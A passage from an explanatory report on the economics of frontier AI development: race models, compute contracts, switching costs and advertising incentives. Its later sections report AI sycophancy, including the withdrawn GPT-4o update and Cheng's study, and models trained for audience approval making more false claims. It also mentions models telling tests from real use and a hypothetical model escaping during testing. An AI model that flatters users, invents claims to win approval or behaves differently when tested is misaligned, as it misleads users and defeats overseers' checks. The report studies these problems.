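Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception, in which adding teams lowers the risk. When capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 6 and enmity were 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five. Frontier developers are closer in capability than this and know more about each other, so the usual result, that more teams raise the risk, probably fits them better. Reducing their number would also give the remaining companies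 more power, which these risk figures don't include.

### Restraint by one developer

In Gan's model, one careful developer cannot reduce the risk of catastrophe much alone. If it cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that a common rule would require, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If the developer cuts its research only to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three made the same cut.

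The improvement would leave the careful developer worse off. Gan's formulas imply that it would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%. Even with the lower risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff would be about a fifth smaller than in the race, while each rival's would more than double. The reduction in risk is still large, so a developer that cared about the public might accept this loss, but one that cared only about its own returns would not.

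Rivals may react more favourably than this. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when a firm believably commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should also slow down, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every developer keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. His main case lies exactly on the boundary, so a small cut has almost no effect on them.

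A voluntary promise by all three to follow the common rule would not hold in Gan's model either, because each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, he expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. In other models, including the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), rivals can pause together without a government's help.

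### Publishing every finding

Gan's other way to end the race is for every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, so that nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would then also advance everyone's models and make them all more dangerous, so each developer would have to take the full danger into account. The developers would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone setting a limit.

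This is consistent with the earlier result that knowledge about rivals makes a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot use those rivals' discoveries. A developer that learns a rival is three months behind has a reason to hurry, but if the rival immediately receives all the developer's findings, the lead disappears.

Real publication would fall far short of this. Even a short delay before publishing would give the discoverer a head start, and developers could keep their best work private. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, would receive the findings too. He also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate, although investors might spend less on research that their competitors could use for free. Publishing dangerous capabilities could also help people misuse them. Full publication is therefore more useful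 for explaining what drives the race than for stopping it.

### Whether safety sells

An important objection to these models is that customers want products that work safely, so a developer that skimped on testing might ship sooner and still lose business. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, precautions only slow a team down, and Gan leaves out what customers pay.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes this argument with a formal model. A provider sells access to its AI system to other firms, which build products on it and bear costs when it is unsafe. These firms will pay more for a safer system, so the provider profits from investing in safety. Competition among these firms generally increases this investment. But the main version of the model has only one provider, so it does not show what happens when frontier developers race each other. It also leaves out catastrophic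 risks.

Consumers also say they would pay for some protections. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and privacy. They valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and keeping their data out of training at only $2.97. All three protections benefit the person who pays for them. People often say they care more about privacy than their behaviour suggests, so they might pay less in a real purchase.

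A business customer might care a great deal about the danger of an AI catastrophe and still have no reason to pay extra for a safer developer. Ordinary failures are something it would pay to avoid. Suppose an AI agent damages a customer's files once in every 1,000 jobs, at a cost of $10,000 each time. A customer that runs 500 jobs a year expects to lose $5,000, so it would pay up to $2,500 a year more for an agent that failed half as often. Now suppose that each of three developers might cause a disaster that harms everyone. If the customer moves to the safest developer, the other two can still harm it, and losing one customer will hardly change how they behave.

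Customers would also struggle to tell which developer was safer. If a careless developer had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, it would have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A careful developer with a tenth of that risk would have a 99% chance, so their records would probably look identical. Testing might not reveal the difference either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

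Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly distinguishes accidents that harm customers from accidents that harm other people. If a coding agent brings down a client's computer systems, the client can sue or buy from someone else. Trout contrasts this with a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. That model might not have any customers yet. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in showing that the market needs insurers, but the distinction is standard in the economics of accidents.

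Research on other industries supports only part of each argument. Trout's review suggests that buyers' willingness to pay can make products safer, but less so when buyers cannot judge safety themselves. It also found that a company's reputation becomes a weaker incentive as competition increases. Studies of environmental damage provide strong evidence that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm they cause. But findings are mixed on whether firms in more competitive industries pollute more, so competition does not always make companies careless towards outsiders.

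Financial pressure may matter more than the number of competitors. Trout cites studies which found that firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. A company that fears running out of money more than causing an accident has a reason to spend less on precautions. Frontier developers that lose billions of dollars a year could be in this position, although unlike most small firms with thin margins, they have investors willing to cover such losses.

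The objection is strongest where common failures and rare disasters have the same cause. A customer who pays for an agent that reliably stays within its instructions may also be paying for work that makes a loss of control less likely. Bengio and colleagues note that malfunctions can erode trust and slow AI adoption, so the whole industry has a reason to prevent them. But each developer bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation, just as it bears only part of the hazard in Gan's model.

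Developers that do more safety research may use some of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety research rose from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing developers increased their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%. With the same safety research under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe was 4%.

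## Computing capacity, long contracts and the need for revenue

Gan assumes that compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI models, will keep growing. A developer has to order compute long before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Most of the payments stay the same however many customers it gets. The company therefore needs its revenue to grow on schedule, and a late model could delay that growth.

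Ordering too little compute is also costly. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that when Anthropic's coding tool became popular in 2025, the company ran so short of compute that it limited free use and raised some prices. In December 2025, Amodei said it was "hard to avoid making a mistake" about how much to buy. Anthropic ran short again in the third quarter of 2026 and bought expensive capacity at short notice, which it gave as the main reason for its loss. The loss also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

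### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. For example, if it used only $80 billion of services over that period, it would owe another $30 billion and receive no services for that money. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, or about 16% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

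The table shows Anthropic's largest contracts. The terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The amount for Google comes from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), which covers Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
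|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach or missed delivery by Microsoft |
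| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach or missed targets by Nscale |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly: $34.9 billion depends on Lambda leasing a site in time |

The SpaceX contract costs the most per month. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Anthropic did not pay the full fee in that quarter. If its revenue reached $25 billion a quarter, the full fee would be 37% of it.

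The $120.5 billion is also a maximum, because Anthropic can give notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If it gave notice at the end of March, it would owe at most seven months of full fees from December onwards, or about $22 billion.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely because they count different things:

- **$475 billion.** The New Republic took this figure from the Wall Street Journal. The six contracts for computing services in the first public prospectus add up to $475.8 billion, so it probably leaves out the Broadcom leases.
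- **$518 billion.** This comes from an earlier, confidential draft, which Reuters described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It covers six partners, including Broadcom, but the SpaceX and Microsoft contracts were smaller then.
- **About $800 billion.** Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in the first public prospectus. The sum includes $145-170 billion of chips that Anthropic expects to buy without having promised a fixed amount.
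- **$895.4 billion.** This is Anthropic's own total, from the amended prospectus. It leaves out those expected chips but includes about $250 billion of leases and other contracts that are not in the table.

Anthropic's own figure is the best measure of what it has signed, but $213.8 billion of it, or 24%, comes from contracts that can be terminated or that depend on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval.

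### Why the payments make delay expensive

About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Payments will average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The brokerage Ashika, cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question*, estimates that Anthropic needs $1.20-1.25 of revenue for each dollar of committed compute to break even. On that estimate, it would need revenue of roughly $140-145 billion a year in that period, about double its third-quarter revenue rate.

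How hard that is depends on how fast Anthropic grows. It would get there in six months if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, in two years at 10%, and in just over six years at 3%. These estimates are rough because Anthropic could end some contracts and will probably sign others.

Ordering compute early has paid off so far. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025 and earned only $4.6 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Demand then surged while the compute bill rose more slowly, and by the second quarter of 2026 each dollar spent on compute brought in $2.08. That figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Ashika expects it to fall again in early 2027, when new capacity arrives ahead of demand.

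Fixed payments make a small drop in revenue more serious. Suppose a developer expects revenue of 100, a compute bill of 80 and other costs of 15. If a late model reduces revenue by 10% and costs stay the same, the expected profit of 5 becomes a loss of 5.

- Model on time: 100 − 80 − 15 = +5
- Model late, with a fixed compute bill: 90 − 80 − 15 = −5
- Model late, with a compute bill that falls with revenue: 90 − 72 − 15 = +3

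With the same delay, the developer makes a loss under a fixed computing contract but a profit under a flexible one. Extra weeks of testing could cause such a loss if customers moved to a rival in the meantime. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as The New Republic noted.

Some of Anthropic's financing adds a direct penalty for slow growth. Anthropic may cover lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. The increase would cost Anthropic $1.68 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so $85 of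 debt would buy $100 of shares at the expense of the other shareholders.

### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI's plans depend even more on future revenue. It told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, then in July raised the figure to $856 billion through the end of 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI expects total revenue of $840 billion over the same period, according to *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, a Reuters summary of Financial Times reporting published by CNA. Compute alone would therefore cost more than the company's expected revenue.

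OpenAI forecasts revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, an ambitious path that requires growth of about 77% a year. Even if it met this forecast, it would use up $278 billion of cash, most of which it has yet to raise. If growth fell short, OpenAI would have to raise more money, spend less on compute or find revenue elsewhere.

OpenAI can change its $856 billion plan more easily than Anthropic can change signed contracts, but OpenAI has signed large contracts too. Its agreement with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). That averages $60 billion a year, 1.5 times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center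 campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). Anthropic expected to have a little over 3.5 gigawatts in 2026.

### Keeping capacity from rivals

A developer that reserves compute also takes it off the market. Suppose suppliers can finish 12 gigawatts of capacity next year and three developers need 4 each. If one reserves 6, the other two can get only 3 each until suppliers build more. The first developer pays for 2 gigawatts it doesn't need, but this could be worthwhile if the shortage slows its rivals.

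There is no good evidence that a frontier developer has bought computing capacity to keep it from rivals. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, which would be enough to explain its purchases. But reserving capacity leaves less for others, whatever the reason. The head of Modal, a company that sells computing power, told Muppidi and Huang that "Anthropic is gobbling up a lot of the capacity."

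Leading cloud companies leased more than 7.4 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity in a single quarter of 2025, more than they leased in all of 2024, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent, *Anthropic announces $50B investment in new US data centers*. Oracle leased the most, much of it for OpenAI.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can afford to build their own data centres, so scarce computing capacity is a bigger obstacle for newcomers. A start-up needs both money and a supplier willing to trust it with a long contract. Even OpenAI has faced doubts about its reliability. A source close to Crusoe, which is building a data-centre campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, said that Microsoft seemed a more reliable tenant than OpenAI, according to Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026).

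Some computing capacity is still available. Amazon and Microsoft have backlogs, but Anthropic found capacity at newer cloud companies and former cryptocurrency miners, which already had land and power.

Scarcity also weakens the case for one developer slowing down alone, because rivals can take the compute it gives up. In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus. Meta considered leasing the space, and the chip-maker Nvidia paid the builder a $150 million deposit to help ensure that the site would use its chips rather than AMD's, according to The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre*. By late April, Exame reported that Microsoft had taken over capacity there and at a site in Norway that OpenAI had also given up. OpenAI did not drop the expansion for safety reasons, but a developer that did would also free space for its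 rivals.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and build competing ones. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and may invest another $20 billion, while Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. In an earlier deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. Suppliers including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its November listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

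Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's investment can return to it as sales. A supplier that invests $5 billion in a customer and receives $30 billion of orders may do well even if its stake loses value, provided the customer can pay. The customer needs revenue from elsewhere to do so, and if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its future sales to that customer.

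These investors have little formal power over Anthropic. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%, and Amazon has no votes or board seat. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". But suppliers can influence the company through the terms of their financing. Amazon will lend up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each available only once Anthropic reaches a set level of computing capacity. If Anthropic chose to expand more slowly, it could lose access to some of this money.

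Suppliers could also cut off Anthropic's compute or change its price. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it could lose customers as well as compute in a dispute with one of them. Anthropic warned that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA. The three companies profit when Anthropic buys more compute, but they also compete with it and could gain if its models fell behind.

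SpaceX is in the strongest position, since it owns xAI and can also end its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. If it did, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity worth $3.1 billion a month, although it normally books 12 to 18 months ahead. SpaceX would lose that income, and it may also depend on Anthropic's models. The New Republic says SpaceX is widely believed to be one of Anthropic's two largest customers. Each company therefore has a reason not to provoke the other.

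Anthropic has begun leasing capacity directly and paying other companies to provide the sites and power, to depend less on its competitors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. This gives it more control but requires it to sign more long leases.

### Whether cheaper compute makes AI safer

A developer can use cheaper compute for safety research as well as for stronger models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice. In the model, competing developers divide their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. The paper calculates how much each developer would spend when it takes its rivals' choices into account.

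When the developers are alike, a higher price for compute makes AI safer only if performance improves faster than safety as spending grows. Suppose that doubling the budget improves a model's performance by 60% but makes its protections only 30% more effective. Cheaper compute would then widen the gap between performance and protection, and a higher price would narrow it. If protections improved faster than performance, a higher price would make AI less safe.

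They also compared subsidising the most safety-conscious developer with subsidising its competitors. The first option is typically better for overall safety if that developer cares much more about safety than the others do, but often worse if it cares only somewhat more. This is relevant to Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company and receives generous financing from its suppliers. The financing is not strictly a subsidy, since the suppliers expect to profit, and the model does not measure how much more careful Anthropic is.

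### Money for caution and ways out

A developer with a lot of capital can afford to delay as well as to move fast. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, according to Israel National News. That sale and the $26 billion from suppliers and other investors brought in about $105 billion. Even with no revenue, Anthropic could therefore pay the $69.8 billion due in the following year and have about $167 billion left, before wages and other costs.

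thezvi similarly points out that Anthropic has spent very little of the money it has raised. The company also generated $5.6 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after its operating costs and investments, in the first nine months of 2026. It could easily afford eight more weeks of testing. The pressure to release on time therefore comes more from its share price, its rivals and the larger payments due later than from any immediate danger of running out of money. OpenAI has less room, because it depends on investors to cover its losses.

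A pause in training can even raise revenue for a while. Anthropic uses the same pool of compute for research and for customers. In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of it went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to paying customers. Demand exceeds supply, so if Anthropic moved a tenth of its total compute from research to customers, it could serve over a third more of them. The benefit would fade if rivals released better models during the pause. A company also gains no such revenue by holding back a finished model for more tests, because the training is already over.

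Developers can sometimes avoid paying for compute they no longer want. Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract, and Nscale may bill it only for delivered capacity. Customers can also let contracts expire. Microsoft declined to renew its rental of computing capacity from Oracle, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). The Abilene case is weaker evidence because OpenAI and Oracle never finalised the lease for the expansion. Their much larger agreement for 4.5 gigawatts remained in place, as Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* explains.

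Reselling capacity is easiest when compute is scarce. A developer that slowed down alone in 2026 could probably have found other users for much of its capacity, if its contracts allowed it. If all the leading developers slowed down together, they would all have spare capacity and few buyers for it. Some chips would also be harder to resell than others. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's chips carry a higher risk than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them, according to UA.News. Anthropic's largest contract, with Broadcom, is for Google's chips.

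## How developers win users and keep them

A developer with large fixed costs needs customers who will still be paying when those costs come due. A better model attracts customers, but leads in capability have been short, so the developer also benefits from anything that makes customers slow to leave when a rival releases a better model.

### What it costs to leave

A switching cost is the money, time or stored information a customer loses by moving to a rival. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that it arises whenever a customer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it after moving.

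A customer switches to a rival only if the gain, after allowing for price, is greater than the switching cost. If switching would lose her $50 worth of time and stored history, she stays until a rival is better by more than $50. If the two products were otherwise equally good value, her current developer could charge her up to $50 more, or let its service get worse by an equivalent amount, without losing her. She would bear the switching cost once but pay the higher price every month, so the $50 limit applies to the total increase. If she expected to use a chatbot for another year, she would accept an extra $4 a month ($48 in total) but not $5 ($60).

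Sellers compete hard to win such a customer because they know she will be profitable later. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) shows this with a model of two sellers and one customer over two years. Serving her costs either seller c₁ in the first year and c₂ in the second, and neither seller can promise its future price.

- Price in the first year: c₁ − s
- Price in the second year: c₂ + s
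- Total: c₁ + c₂

If serving a customer cost any seller $100 a year and switching sellers cost her $50, the seller that won her would charge $150 in the second year. A rival could charge her $100, but she would also have to bear the $50 cost of switching. Each seller would give up that future $50 profit to win her, so competition would push the first year's price down to $50. She would pay $200 over the two years, the same as without a switching cost.

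According to Klemperer, switching costs raise profits in most models because sellers concentrate on the customers they already have instead of competing for one another's, though he acknowledges that there is little convincing evidence from real markets. Arie and Grieco, in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, describe an opposing effect, in which a seller who wants a rival's customers has to charge less to make up for the cost of switching.

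Chatbots are often free at first. A developer can recover the money later without raising the price, by showing advertisements, weakening its privacy terms or spending less on fixing faults. Customers can punish a careless developer mainly by leaving, and the difficulty of switching to another product weakens that punishment.

Switching costs could also make it easier for a developer to be careful. If a rival released a model worth $30 more to each customer, a developer whose customers each had a switching cost of $50 could spend eight more weeks on tests without losing any of them. But new customers have no switching cost, so they would choose the rival, and they would be hard to win over later. Switching costs therefore give developers a reason to hurry while the market is growing fast.

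### Memory, defaults and bundling

ChatGPT can save details about its users and draw on their earlier conversations. This memory improves the service, but it can also discourage users from switching. A person who has told ChatGPT about her job, her family and a long illness would have to repeat much of this to a new chatbot. Switching would be easier if she could transfer that information.

She can take some of it with her. ChatGPT's users can download their conversations, or ask for a summary of what it has stored about them and paste that into another chatbot. Anthropic has built a feature for importing memories into Claude this way. If the summary saved her several hours of explaining, it would remove most of this part of the switching cost, but she would still have to change her habits and replace any links to other software. Smaller developers have more reason to offer such tools than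 large ones. Farrell and Klemperer note that compatibility increases competition and reduces the advantage of already having many customers, so large sellers may prefer to make moving difficult.

A default is the product people get if they make no choice. Google can bundle Gemini with Android phones, the Chrome browser and its office software, while most rivals have to persuade people to visit a website or install an app. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic has evidently not had the same success with consumers as with businesses.

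Defaults explain only part of these figures. ChatGPT came first even though OpenAI didn't own a phone operating system or a browser. Newsbeast, a Greek news site relaying an Axios report, links Google's gains among consumers to Gemini models that outperformed OpenAI's.

In September 2025, in a case about Google's monopoly in online search, a US federal judge barred the company from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome or the Gemini app. Google may still pay phone makers to install Gemini, but a later order limited default contracts to one year. These rules mainly cover Google's contracts with other companies and leave it considerable freedom to promote Gemini in its own products.

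### From free users to company contracts

Anthropic's prospectus calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", according to The New Republic, because people who like Claude press their employers to buy it. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described the same approach to investors before they went public.

A developer can profit from free use even if very few users bring in a contract. If a free user costs $10 a year to serve, 5,000 of them cost $50,000. The developer comes out ahead if just one of them persuades an employer to sign a contract that earns the developer $60,000.

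A company may find it harder than an individual to stop using a model, because it may have to retrain staff, rewrite software and repeat its security checks. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so embedded in customers' systems for testing and releasing software that a better rival model would not displace it. The analysts expect a lead on performance tests to lose half its value within six to 12 months. They think switching costs last longer, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement of those costs.

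The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Neither this growth nor the ninefold rise in existing customers' spending measures lock-in, because a company could spend far more on Claude and still leave easily.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets people switch between models from several developers in a few clicks while keeping the same files and habits. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar tools from Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026).

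On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI chose the latest cut-off date it could but decided not to supply any new models in the meantime.

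The decision also had a commercial advantage. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision strengthens Codex and turns access to models into "a competitive instrument". OpenAI gives up sales through Cursor but can recover some if programmers move to Codex. Both explanations may be true, and either would have led to the same decision.

Programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, so the change makes switching less convenient but doesn't prevent it. But a tool that offers many developers' models depends on companies that may compete with its owner.

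### What advertising rewards

More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so OpenAI has a strong reason to earn money by showing them advertisements. OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026, after the company introduced advertisements for free users. According to The New Republic, she argued that OpenAI risked copying social media companies, which design their products to hold people's attention.

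How a customer pays changes what the developer gains from extra use. If each conversation costs the developer 1 cent and brings in 3 cents from advertisements, a user who has five conversations a day instead of three raises the daily profit from 6 cents to 10. If she paid a fixed subscription instead, the two extra conversations would cost the developer 2 cents and bring in nothing. A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to please her so that she renews, but not to keep her talking.

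Usage fees also reward developers for increasing use, but customers have a reason to watch the bill. They do not always watch it closely. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant who said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

OpenAI has promised that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers, and says it does not optimise for the time users spend on it. Outsiders would struggle to check the second claim, because many changes that make a chatbot more useful also make people use it more. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Newsbeast, OpenAI missed its internal targets for revenue and user numbers in the months before April 2026. A manager who is missing such a target has a reason to keep any change that raises usage.

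Some users would leave a chatbot to avoid advertisements. In the survey of AI subscriptions described earlier, people valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 a month. At that value, a user with a switching cost of $50 would gain by moving to an otherwise equal chatbot without sponsored answers only if she expected to use it for at least eight months.

### How approval becomes flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will make the model agree more often, even if nobody at the company wants that. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement or praise.

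In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it praise poor ideas and encourage users' doubts and anger. Many users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had suggested that they liked the update, and OpenAI released it although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

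Less obvious flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The version of GPT-4o tested was from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

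Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In a separate experiment, 804 people read an AI's verdict on a hypothetical dispute, and approval raised the ratings for quality and future use by the same percentages.

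These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they don't show whether people prefer flattery to neutral advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

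More flattery does not always win more approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that people's ratings rose as answers went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the flattery became strong. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with two flattering versions and a blunt "objective" one on everyday tasks. People were most satisfied with the ordinary assistant, rating it 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for the blunt one. Flattery also did not prolong conversations, which averaged 3.28 exchanges with the most flattering version and 3.57 with the blunt one.

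A developer that wants approval therefore has a reason to avoid bluntness but little reason to flatter users as much as the withdrawn GPT-4o update did. Users may mistake milder flattery for good advice, which makes it hard for them to punish the developer for it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described the approving chatbot as objective about as often as the disapproving one.

### Training models to win an audience

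El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of training language models to win customers, votes or attention. They used small open-weight models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama). In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and a second model, playing 20 different customers, chose between them and gave reasons. They then trained the first model to write more like the pitch most customers preferred and to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements and social media posts about the news.

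They then tested each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or news articles. A model that had not improved would win 50% of these contests. They also used another AI model to look for false claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
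| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

As the models learned what the audience preferred, they made false claims more often in five of the six cases, even though they had been instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model invented a silicone case, and in one post, a model raised a reported death toll from 78 to 80.

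Greater success did not consistently come with less honesty. Llama's news posts won more contests while containing fewer false claims, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but sold hardly any better. Some of the increases in falsehood were also small, such as about three more false sales pitches per 1,000 for Llama. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods.

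The simulated customers were a fair guide to real ones in the one case El and Zou checked. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. Frontier models are far larger and go through more safety training, so the rates could be very different for them. But the experiment supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, which was that rewarding approval changed the model in ways the company had not intended.

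### Whether customers really stay

Many companies try to avoid depending on one developer. Newsbeast reports that corporate technology teams have been avoiding long commitments to particular models, and that large Wall Street banks focus on letting staff choose among several. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, also sells access to OpenAI's models.

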